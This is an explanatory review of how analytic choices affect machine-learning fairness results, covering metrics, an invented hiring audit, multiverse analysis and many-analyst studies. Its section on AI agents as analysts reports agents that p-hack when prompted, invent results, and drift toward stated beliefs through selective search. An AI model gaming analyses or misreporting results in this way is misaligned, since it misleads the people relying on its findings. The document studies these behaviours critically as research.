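# Reproducibility and reporting of machine-learning fairness results when the analysis could have been done differently

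## What a fairness result is and where choices enter it

Banks, employers and public agencies use machine-learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. A fairness result is a number that compares how such a system treats different groups of people. A fairness claim is the conclusion someone draws from that number, for instance that a hiring tool gives women and men similar chances. Researchers publish these results in papers, and companies publish them in audits.

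Every fairness result comes out of a pipeline, the sequence of steps from raw data to reported figure. Analysts select the data, clean it, train a model, set a threshold, form the groups and compute a metric. At most of these steps, a competent analyst could have chosen differently. The freedom to analyse the same data in several reasonable ways, which may give different results, is called analytic flexibility.

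### From a score to a decision

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, usually two, such as grant or refuse. Most classifiers first compute a score for each person, typically a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely some outcome is, such as repaying a loan. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) used a classifier that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They note that the default threshold is usually 0.5, and every score at or above it counts as a yes. But an agency with a limited budget often ranks people by score and acts only on the 10% or 25% in greatest need, so the same model selects a different set of people.

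Developers train a classifier on past cases with known outcomes and hold back other cases, called the test set, to check it. Each test case has a true label $Y$, which is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, and a prediction $\hat{Y}$. The true-positive rate is the share of people with $Y=1$ who have $\hat{Y}=1$, and the false-positive rate is the share of people with $Y=0$ who have $\hat{Y}=1$. In lending, where $Y=1$ means the borrower repays and $\hat{Y}=1$ means the loan is approved, the true-positive rate is the share of reliable borrowers who get the loan, and the false-positive rate is the share of eventual defaulters who get it.

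A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups being compared. It need not be an input to the model. Developers sometimes have to leave race out for legal reasons, but Simson and colleagues point out that this does not necessarily make the model fairer, because other inputs often correlate with race. An auditor therefore needs data on the attribute even when the model does not use it.

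### Three measures of a difference between groups

Write $G$ for the protected attribute and $s_g = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g)$ for the selection rate of group $g$, the share of its members who receive the positive decision. The demographic parity gap is the highest selection rate minus the lowest:

$$\text{DP gap} = \max_g s_g - \min_g s_g .$$

The equalized odds gap uses the two error-related rates, computed separately in each group:

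$$\text{EO gap} = \max\Big\{\max_g \text{TPR}_g - \min_g \text{TPR}_g,\;\; \max_g \text{FPR}_g - \min_g \text{FPR}_g\Big\}.$$

Both gaps range from 0 (no difference) to 1. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) defines them in this form, which works for any number of groups. Simson and colleagues use the largest difference between any two groups, which is equivalent.

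The impact ratio divides instead of subtracting. It compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate:

$$\text{IR}_g = \frac{s_g}{\max_h s_h}.$$

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) sets out a well-known threshold for this ratio, the "four-fifths rule", in guidelines on employee selection from 1978. Federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8, but not one above it, as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

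The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its own regulations. The EEOC projected a final rescission of the guidelines for November 2026 in its agenda, according to the National Law Review. The ratio is also used outside the guidelines. Tomar notes that New York City's Local Law 144 requires published audits of hiring tools to report it by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these.

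The three measures can give conflicting results for the same system. Suppose that 40% of one group and 30% of another would repay a loan, and that a perfect classifier approves exactly those people. Its equalized odds gap is 0, because it makes no errors in either group, but its demographic parity gap is 0.10. The same difference in selection rates can also correspond to different impact ratios. Rates of 0.40 and 0.34 differ by 0.06 and give a ratio of 0.85, while rates of 0.12 and 0.06 also differ by 0.06 but give a ratio of 0.50. The measures also need different data. The equalized odds gap requires true outcomes, and an employer seldom learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

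### One set of decisions, three ways to group people

An invented audit shows how much a single choice can affect a fairness result. An employer's screening software scores 1,425 applicants and selects some of them for interview. It selects 400 of the 1,000 people in Group A (a selection rate of 0.40), 136 of the 400 in Group B (0.34) and 6 of only 25 in Group C (0.24).

The auditor can keep the three groups apart, merge the two smaller ones, or leave out the smallest as too small to measure.

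| Groups compared | Selection rates | Demographic parity gap | Lowest impact ratio | Below 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.40, 0.34, 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.60 | Yes |
| A, and B with C | 0.40, 0.334 | 0.066 | 0.835 | No |
| A and B only | 0.40, 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.85 | No |

The verdict under the four-fifths rule changes from the first row to the second, even though the software's decision about every applicant stays the same. Group C's low rate has little effect on the merged group's rate because 400 of the 425 people in that group come from B.

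The equalized odds gap changes in the same way. Suppose a later skills test, given to everyone, shows that 500 people in A, 200 in B and 10 in C were qualified, and that the software selected 350, 116 and 5 of them. The true-positive rates are then 0.70, 0.58 and 0.50. Among unqualified people, the software selected 50 of 500 in A, 20 of 200 in B and 1 of 15 in C, so the false-positive rates are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.07. With three groups, the gap is 0.20, the difference between the true-positive rates of A and C. Merging B and C reduces it to 0.124, and leaving C out reduces it to 0.12.

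On a fixed set of decisions, merging or dropping groups can only shrink these gaps or leave them unchanged, and can only raise the lowest impact ratio or leave it unchanged. A merged group's rate is a weighted average of the original groups' rates, so it cannot lie outside their range. Dropping a group can remove the highest or lowest rate but cannot create a new extreme. Even when an auditor has innocent reasons for using coarse groups, any resulting error makes the system look fairer.

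Each row of the table has a precedent. Tomar's audits keep any group with at least 25 people in the test data, a threshold that C narrowly meets. Under New York City's rules, which Tomar also describes, an auditor may exclude a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and C makes up 1.75%. Simson and colleagues list comparing the majority with everyone else as an option an analyst might use. They also list dropping small groups, because analysts do it for privacy, reliability or convenience, but they strongly discourage it.

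There is reason for caution about C, because its result depends on two interviews among 1,425 applicants. If the software had selected two more members of C, the group's rate would have been 0.32 and its impact ratio exactly 0.80, which is not below the threshold. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC guidelines also allow the agencies to look at the procedure's effects over a longer period or in similar circumstances elsewhere. This takes time and more data, but it keeps C in the analysis.

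### Three ways to repeat a result

Someone who doubts the figure of 0.60 can check it in several ways, but researchers have not agreed on what to call them. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) offers usable terms. Reproducibility concerns the same question, data and analysis, as in whether the employer's code gives 0.60 when run again on the same 1,425 applicants. Replicability concerns the same question with independent data, as in whether next year's applicants give a similar figure. Robustness concerns the same question and data with a justifiable alternative analysis, as in whether the conclusion holds if another competent auditor forms the groups differently.

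The Center, which promotes open research practices, had itself added to the confusion. Some of its "reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most researchers would call replication.

Usage varies as much among machine-learning authors. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) uses the three words in nearly the same senses and adds a fourth, "generalisable", for a conclusion that holds when both the data and the analysis change. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) uses "replicability" for when a different team writes its own code, possibly with different data. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) draws the same three distinctions but calls them methods, results and inferential reproducibility. Readers who see "reproducible"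 in a fairness paper should therefore check what was held fixed.

Even the first and narrowest check can fail. Pineau and colleagues cite a study by Raff of 255 machine-learning manuscripts, in which 63.5% of the results could be obtained again. The figure was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not respond, though authors who knew their work would hold up may have been more willing to help. Sharing code and data greatly reduces this problem but does not make a result robust. The employer's code can return 0.835 on every run, on any machine, and the figure will still depend on the decision to merge B with C.

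### Where the variation comes from

Five things can make a fairness result come out differently.

| Source | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Which people happen to be in the data | Another month's applicants include 8 selected people from C instead of 6 |
| Training randomness | The random numbers used in training and in splitting the data | Two runs with identical settings disagree about applicants near the threshold |
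| Design decisions | The model or its decisions | Grouping income into bands; selecting the top 10% instead of all scores above 0.5 |
| Evaluation decisions | Only the way of scoring a finished model | Merging B and C; testing on one county |
| Computing hardware | The machine that runs the code | Different rounding shifts a score slightly across the threshold |

Sampling is the familiar source of uncertainty, and statisticians express it with confidence intervals. Training randomness arises because many programs draw random numbers as they learn. The analyst can fix these draws by setting a seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, but no seed is more correct than another. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) treats new seeds and new splits between training and test data as a matter of "statistical replicability", because they change the technical set-up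 and should not affect the claim. In practice these two sources often mix. In Tomar's audits the seed also determined which rows of data entered the analysis, so a rerun with a new seed changed both the sample and the random steps.

A design decision can change what happens to people, but an evaluation decision cannot, because the model and its outputs are already fixed. Dropping a group from the data can be either kind of decision. A developer who drops group C from the training data may change the model for everyone, while an auditor who drops C from the test data changes only the reported number. Variation across designs may therefore mean that a fairer system was available. When only the evaluation varies, the differing results all describe the same system, which leaves room for fairness hacking, where someone chooses metrics, groups or test data for the verdict they give.

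Many of these decisions go unnoticed. Simson and colleagues distinguish choices that developers weigh against alternatives, such as the type of model, from choices they make out of habit, such as taking the logarithm of income because that is common practice. Other decisions don't look like choices when they are made. For example, a budget cut may force an agency to move its threshold after the model is finished, and nobody may think to recompute the fairness metric.

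Hardware is the source with the least evidence. Pineau and colleagues list a different computer architecture as one possible change of analysis, then assume that changing computers makes a negligible difference. That assumption is plausible for a gap of 0.16 but less safe for a ratio of exactly 0.80.

A fairness conclusion that rests on only one pipeline is a single-pipeline claim. The thesis to be tested is that such claims are fragile, meaning that other defensible options would often have led to a different conclusion. An option is defensible if a competent analyst could justify it for the stated question before seeing the result, which rules out dropping a group because the audit would otherwise fail. The thesis would be wrong if defensible pipelines nearly always led to the same conclusion. It would also be wrong if their results differed no more than reruns with a new seed do, because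 the variation could then be noise rather than an effect of analysts' choices. Testing the thesis requires computing the result many times. Social scientists do this with multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of a listed set of options.

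## How the social sciences measure dependence on analytic choices

Psychologists developed multiverse analysis because they suspected that many published effects in their field were false positives. A typical psychology paper supports its claim with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Someone who tests a nonexistent effect once, with an analysis fixed beforehand, therefore has a 5% chance of getting a significant result.

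### Undisclosed flexibility and forking paths

That chance rises quickly when researchers can pick among several tests. With two independent tests it is $1-0.95^2$, or about 10%, and with 36 it is 84%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it still exceeds 5%. Trying one analysis after another until something comes out significant is called p-hacking.

In the subtitle of *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn warned that undisclosed flexibility "allows presenting anything as significant". They used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the flexibility in ordinary choices, such as when to stop collecting data or which background variables to control for. They also proposed six rules, which *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes as mostly about transparency. For example, authors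 should disclose their data collection plan, all the variables they collected and how they filtered the data.

Such rules catch a researcher who runs twenty analyses and hides nineteen. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out in 2013 that an honest researcher who runs only one can have the same problem. Suppose she notices a few extreme values, decides they are recording errors and removes them. She might have kept them if they had looked less odd or had fallen in the other group. Each decision is sensible given the data, but a different sample would have led her to a different test. The 5% guarantee doesn't cover a procedure that adapts to the data, even if she stated her hypothesis in advance and never searched for a significant result. Gelman and Loken called the branching set of analyses a "garden of forking paths". The tests she would have run on different data create what they called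 an "invisible multiplicity", as Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) recount in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis. The same problem arises when an auditor merges Group C with Group B because C's selection rate looks erratic.

### Many analysts, one dataset

A single paper doesn't show what the researcher would have found with a different analysis. One way to find out is to give many teams the same data and question. In 2018 Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran a similar exercise with brain-imaging data in 2020. In 2022 Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams estimate how immigration affects support for the welfare state,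 and the estimates varied substantially.

The results of these projects are hard to combine. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, a review, found only three many-analyst studies in the social sciences, including the red-card study, with effect sizes and standard errors that could be compared across analysts. The brain-imaging teams reported yes-or-no verdicts without effect sizes, and the immigration teams each reported several results without indicating which one to use.

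Some also suspected that organisers had picked unusually contentious questions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) addressed this concern with a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. For each study, at least five analysts received the same single claim and the original data. In total, 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses.

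Of these reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. The numerical estimates agreed less well. On Cohen's *d*, which expresses an effect in standard deviations, 34% fell within 0.05 of the original and 57% fell within 0.20.

Every analyst agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half agreed for 80 of them. If each reanalysis had a 74% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all five would agree on only about 22% of claims. Disagreement therefore seems to be concentrated in some claims, while others are fairly robust to reanalysis.

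Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly departed from the original results about as often as others, and larger samples didn't visibly reduce disagreement. But nearly half of the claims from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. Most fairness audits resemble observational studies because race and sex are not randomly assigned.

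The study has biases that could make the original results look either more or less robust than they are. Aczel and colleagues dropped studies whose data they could not obtain or whose original result they could not reproduce, which probably removed some of the weakest. The analysts had also read the original papers, so the published method may have anchored them. On the other hand, scientists like to report something new, and some of the alternative analyses may have been worse than the original.

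Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, found a similar rate of agreement in 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. More than 85% of the claims were computationally reproducible. In robustness checks, 72% of significant estimates remained significant and in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of its published size.

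### Running every combination

A many-analyst study needs dozens of experts. In 2016, Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel proposed a less demanding method, in which one team runs the alternative analyses itself. They originally varied only how the data were processed, but researchers now use the term "multiverse analysis" for varying choices at any stage. Short and colleagues divide the work into five steps.

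The team first chooses which stages of the analysis to vary and which number to track, such as an effect size. It then lists the decisions and the options for each. Short and colleagues give an example in which three ways to measure the explanatory variable, two ways to process the data, three statistical models and two estimation methods yield $3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 = 36$ pipelines. The team may have to exclude some of these, because options that are reasonable separately can be incompatible. For example, an aggressive rule for removing outliers may leave too few cases for a complex model. The team should document every exclusion and, ideally, register the list before computing anything.

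The third step is to run all the remaining pipelines, and the fourth is to plot the results. In the last step, the team interprets the spread of results, looks for the decisions that cause it and considers what it implies for the original claim. The next section covers the dispute over how to decide which options belong on the list.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published a closely related method, specification curve analysis, in 2020. A specification is one complete set of choices, equivalent to a universe in a multiverse. Researchers identify the justified, valid and non-redundant specifications, display the results, and test them jointly. Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to a 2014 study by Jung and colleagues that reported that hurricanes with feminine names cause more damage than those with masculine ones. The finding did not hold up when they varied which storms to include,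 how to measure the variables and which regression model to use.

The upper panel of the display shows every estimate from smallest to largest, usually with its confidence interval. The lower panel marks the choices that produced each estimate directly beneath it. If the marks for one option cluster at the left or right, that option is associated with low or high estimates, respectively.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) plots such a curve for the immigration question, using 4,392 specifications. The estimates ranged from negative to positive, and 71% were negative. Specifications that measured immigration by the stock of migrants in a country tended to give negative estimates, while those that used the annual flow tended to give positive ones. Readers who disagree about the effect of immigration can therefore use the curve to focus their disagreement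 on which measure is appropriate.

A multiverse analysis can also strengthen a claim. Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study that found news outlets cover China more when their country imports more from it. They varied six decisions, including the search terms, the measure of distance from China and the statistical model, which gave 144 combinations. All estimates were positive, and most intervals excluded zero.

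### Testing the whole curve at once

Suppose 20 of 36 specifications are significant. It is tempting to treat this as 20 successes in 36 trials, but the specifications share most of their data and many of their choices. One lucky sample can make a large block of them significant together. The joint test in specification curve analysis deals with this by finding out what the whole curve would look like if there were no effect. For a simple experiment it works as follows:

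1. Run every specification on the real data and record one summary $T$, such as the median estimate or the share of significant results.
2. Remove the effect from a copy of the data, for example by shuffling the labels that record who received the treatment. Only chance then links treatment and outcome.
3. Run every specification on this copy and record the same summary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with $B$ fresh copies, giving $T_1, \dots, T_B$.

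If large values of $T$ count as evidence of an effect, the joint p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

Each shuffled copy of the data goes through every specification, so overlap between specifications affects the shuffled curves just as it affects the real one. If 2 of 499 copies each produce 20 or more significant results, then $p = 3/500 = 0.006$.

A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that the effect is zero in every specification. It doesn't identify the correct specification or establish the size of the effect, and it can't rule out an error common to all the specifications, such as an unmeasured confounding variable. The result applies only to the listed specifications, so an analyst who drops unfavourable ones after seeing their estimates can still get a small p-value. A large p-value doesn't show that the effect is absent.

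The share of specifications that support a claim is also not the probability that the claim is true, as Short and colleagues stress. An analyst can triple an option's weight in the count, without adding any evidence, by splitting it into three nearly identical versions. Short and colleagues recommend treating the results as a set of possibilities, each of which follows from defensible choices.

### AI agents as analysts

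Manual multiverses are laborious and limited to the alternatives that one team thinks of. Several groups have now used AI agents instead, which are programs that use language models to write and run code.

Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 such analyses. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but made all other choices itself. The three datasets were the red-card data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers and a long-running US election survey. A second AI checked the transcripts for problems such as invented results and rejected about a third of the runs. Results still varied among the remaining analyses, and on the survey question, about television news and political views, even the direction of the effect varied.

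Agents openly encouraged to p-hack supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told that it was implausible. The checker rejected 57% of the analyses from the p-hacking prompt and 21% of those from the sceptical one. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

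Miao and colleagues, however, found that a stated belief could be enough to shift agents' estimates. They gave agents opposing views on four questions, told all of them to analyse the data rigorously, and had each agent fit 100 models over ten rounds before choosing one to report. On immigration, the average estimates of the two camps differed by 0.020, which was 72% of the 0.028 difference among 42 human teams with a declared position.

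The amount of searching probably explains much of the contrast with Bertran's result. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs obtained nearly the same estimates. The estimates diverged as each agent chose what to try next, and diverged further when each selected its final model. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes, the two groups' estimates still differed by 0.008, so a substantial part of the original gap could have arisen with no real effect in the data.

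An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports (86%), and a majority of human experts found none in 31 of a sample of 40 (78%). These results are limited evidence that the analyses were sound, because the reviewers saw only a structured summary of each analysis and the human experts often disagreed with one another.

Miao and colleagues also proposed a way to use agents as a check on published claims. Their m-value measures how unusual a reported result $t_0$ is among the analyses that someone might have run on the same data $D$:

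$$m(t_0) = 2\min\Big\{\Pr_{A\sim\Pi}\big[T(D,A)\le t_0\big],\ \Pr_{A\sim\Pi}\big[T(D,A)\ge t_0\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $A$ is an analysis drawn from a distribution $\Pi$ of acceptable analyses, and $T(D,A)$ is its result. An m-value is analogous to a p-value, except that the analysis varies while the data stay fixed. In practice the agents' own specifications stand in for $\Pi$. The central 95% of their immigration estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis mattered more here than sampling error.

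By this measure, 13.5% of the human results were among the most extreme 5% of analyses. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with selective reporting. But it could also mean that human experts and AI agents favour different methods, since about a fifth of the human specifications used methods that the agents had not tried. The m-value treats frequency across analyses as a probability, which Short and colleagues warn against. It is meaningful only relative to a declared $\Pi$, and another set of agents could produce a different $\Pi$. In this case, rebuilding the distribution with another company's model changed few classifications.

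### Finance and cancer research

Agents also make it feasible to reanalyse a whole literature. The teams in Brodeur's project spent an average of 13 active days on each article, according to *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). Gao and Xiao had agents examine 324 finance papers and estimate 62,409 specifications. On average, only 25% of a paper's specifications gave an effect in the published direction with a p-value below 0.10. Regardless of p-value, 68% of specifications preserved the published direction.

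The 25% is far below Brodeur's 72%, but the two numbers measure different things. Gao and Xiao found the original data or code for only 20 papers. For most of the others, the agents rebuilt the data from current versions of the databases, and they reproduced 42% of the main estimates. Rebuilding errors can't fully explain the difference, because the average for the reproduced claims was still only 41%.

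The grids were also a strict test. Each combined options for the four to eight choices that an agent judged most consequential, so many specifications differed from the original in several ways at once. Among reproduced claims, the paper's own specification supported the claim 81% of the time when significance was computed by the grid's method. That share fell to 64% when one choice was changed and to 47% when three or more were changed. Readers can therefore learn little from a robustness percentage unless they know how far the alternatives were from the original.

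Conclusions in cancer research appeared much less dependent on analytic choices. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to reanalyse 20 papers based on a large US cancer registry. The agents fully reproduced 579 findings, then looked for defensible changes to the analysis that would seriously affect a conclusion. They flagged 55 findings (9.5%). A coauthor with medical expertise examined ten of the high-scoring cases in depth. In nine, the evidence did not establish that a defensible alternative would seriously change the conclusion, and one remained unresolved.

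In one of the nine, an agent redefined bone cancer by using different registry codes, which added 3,974 records. Survival then appeared to have improved significantly since the 1990s, contrary to the paper. But the extra records changed which disease the study was about, and the registry's manuals supported the original definition. The open case concerned a paper that attributed a rise in head and neck melanomas mainly to the nasal cavity. A direct comparison found no significant difference between nasal and other sites, but the data were noisy and the reviewer wanted a statistician's opinion.

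The medical result is encouraging but has limitations. A single coauthor reviewed ten cases. Many of the findings, such as the average age at diagnosis, were descriptive and left less room for analytic choice than a causal claim in finance. The main procedure also changed one decision at a time, so it would miss conclusions that fail only when several choices change together.

The review shows how much depends on which analyses count as "defensible". An alternative analysis can look reasonable in a summary but prove indefensible when someone who knows the database reads the manual. Some of the analyses that passed review in Miao's experiment might have failed this kind of check. The number of reversed conclusions is therefore a measure of fragility only after someone has investigated each case.

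### When the result is a fairness metric

All these methods also apply to fairness results, but the joint test needs particular care because a fairness metric often has no natural null hypothesis, whereas psychology can usually test whether an effect is zero. An auditor may only want to describe a gap or compare an impact ratio with 0.8.

Shuffling the group labels removes any systematic link between decisions and group membership. The demographic parity gap still averages more than zero, because it can't be negative and chance differences between groups make it positive. In the invented audit of 1,425 applicants, the three-group gap would average about 0.09 after shuffling, largely because Group C has only 25 members. The observed gap of 0.16 should therefore be compared with that average rather than with zero.

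Psychologists who p-hack are looking for an effect, but a company defending its software may hope to find no difference. Small samples and noisy measurements then help the company, because they make a real gap harder to distinguish from chance. In the cancer reanalysis, a paper had wrongly treated the lack of a significant increase in other cancers as evidence that there was none, although its confidence intervals still allowed for one. Someone who wants to show that a system treats groups similarly needs evidence that the gap is smaller than a stated margin, which a non-significant joint test doesn't provide.

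The largest difference in machine-learning fairness research is that the analyst may also build the system being measured. The 29 red-card teams all studied decisions that referees had already made. A fairness multiverse that varies design decisions compares different systems, so the spread of its results reflects both real differences between the systems and uncertainty about each one.

This complicates the search for a good result. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, studied a simple model in which $L$ independent analyses all estimate the same true value $\theta$ without bias, each with standard error $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A researcher who reports the largest estimate gets, for large $L$, roughly

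$$\theta + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln L}{n}}.$$

With $\theta=0$, $\sigma=1$, $n=100$ and 2,981 analyses, the reported value averages 0.354. Its standard deviation across studies is 0.033, compared with 0.100 for a single analysis chosen in advance. Two teams that repeat the whole search on new data will therefore tend to report similar values, both well above $\theta$.

A developer who tries many models and reports the one with the smallest gap faces the same problem in the opposite direction. But Biau's model assumes that every analysis has the same target, whereas the models a developer tries can have different true gaps. The selected model may be fairer than the others, may have benefited from chance in the test data, or both. To find out, the developer can measure its gap on data that played no part in the search. If the result is disappointing and the developer picks another model and tests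 it on the same people, those data have become part of the search and no longer provide an independent check.

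## Fixing the claim, the options and the plan in advance

An analyst cannot judge whether an option is defensible without knowing what question the analysis should answer, so the work starts with the claim. The employer in the invented audit might say that its screening software "treats all groups fairly", which is too vague for any calculation to contradict. A testable version could read:

> When version 3 of the software invites every applicant who scores at least 0.5, Groups A, B and C will each have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 among people applying for warehouse jobs in 2027. The employer will use the result to decide whether to keep the software.

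This claim specifies the system (version 3), the population (people applying for warehouse jobs in 2027), the groups (A, B and C, kept separate), the metric (the impact ratio), the threshold (a score of 0.5), the tolerance (a ratio of 0.8) and the intended use. The tolerance is how much difference the employer will accept, and it has to come from law, policy or a judgement about harm because it can't be derived from the data. The intended use determines how much evidence is enough. To choose between two products, the employer only needs to know which has the smaller gap, but to decide whether to keep one, it needs to know whether that product's gap is acceptable.

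Writing down the groups also shows which ones are missing. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) compared 36 datasets used in fairness research with human rights charters and anti-discrimination law. Every legal source surveyed protects religion, but none of the datasets recorded it. Three recorded disability or health, but no experiment used that information. A general claim of fairness based on such data usually covers only a few attributes, such as race and sex.

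### Listing the decisions

With the claim fixed, the analyst goes through the pipeline stage by stage and records each decision, the option in use and where it came from. Part of the list for the employer's software might look like this:

| Stage | Decision | Option in use | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | What to do with incomplete applications | Delete them | Default in the code library |
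| Preprocessing | How to represent work experience | Four bands | Developer's habit |
| Training | Which type of model to use | A combination of many decision trees | Comparison of three types |
| Threshold | What score earns an interview | 0.5 | Default in the code library |
| Evaluation | How to form the groups | Merge B and C | Convenience |
| Evaluation | Which metric to report | Impact ratio | Advice from lawyers |

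The last column suggests where to look for alternatives, because defaults and habits have no argument behind them to examine, unlike a choice the developer made after comparing three types of model. One way to find them is to read the code and note every setting the programmer left unspecified. In this case, the list also reveals a conflict, because the claim keeps B and C separate but the evaluation merges them.

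### What fairness papers leave unstated

Published research often omits the information needed for such a list. Simson and colleagues reviewed 142 publications, which used the 36 datasets in 280 experiments. They searched each paper, its supplements and any code they could find. In 41 of the 262 experiments that involved a prediction task (16%), they could not work out which variable the model predicted. In 23 (9%), they could not work out which attributes the researchers treated as protected.

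The input variables were unclear in 132 of the 280 experiments, about half. For 34 of these, someone who knew the dataset could have made an educated guess. Analysis code was available for only 108 experiments (39%). The main sample ends in 2021, but a smaller check of papers from 2023 found largely the same practices.

Papers can name the same dataset but treat its small groups differently. COMPAS, a popular dataset of risk scores for criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, has six racial categories. Of 69 publications that used it, 59 gave enough information to reconstruct how they handled race, and those 59 handled it in eight different ways. Thirty-eight dropped some groups and 20 merged some. Only one kept all six categories, so no other publication had Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups. In 53 of the 59, just two groups remained.

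Fully documenting a choice doesn't make it correct. Ten of 22 publications that used another popular dataset, German Credit, reported extracting each person's sex from it, but the column they used doesn't contain enough information to do this. Readers could catch the error only because the papers described this step.

Simson and colleagues also tested whether such differences matter, using records of a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing. Nine publications had used these records in seven ways, which varied in the version of the dataset, the protected attribute and the coding of that attribute. They trained 13 models under each of the seven set-ups and ranked them. Rankings by F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, were similar across set-ups, with an average correlation of 0.75. Rankings by equalized odds gap had an average correlation of only 0.04, so a model's fairness ranking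 in one set-up barely predicted its ranking in another.

That number probably overstates how much arbitrary choices matter. Some of the set-ups compared age groups and others compared occupations or marital statuses, and the model that is fairest by age need not be fairest by marital status. The models also differed less in fairness than in performance, with an average range of 0.10 against 0.20, so chance could more easily change their fairness ranking. Even so, readers who are told only that a paper used the bank data don't know which groups it compared.

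### When an option is defensible

Short and colleagues suggest asking whether a pipeline would pass peer review if it were the only one in the paper. The justification can come from theory, statistical reasoning, evidence that the method works, or common practice. Common practice is a poor guide in fairness research. Thirty-eight published COMPAS analyses dropped racial groups, so a literature review would list dropping them as an established option. Short and colleagues acknowledge that relying on precedent can reproduce a field's conventions and its publication bias. A safer test is whether the option tests the claim as written.

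Options that pass this test one at a time may still not be interchangeable. Steegen and colleagues (2016) designed multiverse analysis for choices that are often arbitrary, such as where to split a continuous variable into categories. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021), Del Giudice and Gangestad objected that researchers were treating choices as arbitrary without explaining why. Two alternatives may measure a concept with different accuracy, estimate different effects, or estimate the same effect with different precision. Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore sort decisions into three types:

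- **Equivalent (Type E).** The analyst has good reason to expect the alternatives to answer the question about equally well. If some people applied twice, counting their first or their latest application might be such a choice.
- **Non-equivalent (Type N).** At least one alternative is clearly worse, or answers another question. It doesn't belong in the same multiverse.
- **Uncertain (Type U).** The analyst can't tell, or suspects a difference but doesn't know which alternative is better. Any multiverse should then be openly exploratory.

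Their main worry is that a few unsound options can affect most of the analyses. Suppose an analysis involves five decisions with two options each, and only one option in each pair is sound. The multiverse then has $2^5 = 32$ universes, and only one of them, or 3%, uses sound options throughout. With three options per decision, and still only one sound, the share falls to $1/3^5$, or 0.4%. The median of all the results is then very weak evidence on the question, although the large number of analyses makes it look authoritative.

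Del Giudice and Gangestad discuss a study of teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. The researchers measured well-being with more than 15,000 combinations of questionnaire items, some with just one question. For one 25-item questionnaire, Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that about 80% of the variation in the full score is signal rather than noise, compared with about 14% for a single item. Noisy measures make a real association look weaker.

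Poor options can hide a problem in a fairness audit in the same way. Combining the invented audit's three ways of forming groups with ten variations that don't affect the result gives 30 universes. In 20 of them, the lowest impact ratio is above 0.8, because both merging Group C and dropping it raise the ratio. An auditor could report that two-thirds of analyses found no problem, although none of those 20 compared the three groups that the claim names.

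Poorly justified options can also inflate variation. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe Auspurg's critique of a multiverse whose results varied widely. Once Auspurg had settled on a clear target quantity, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation.

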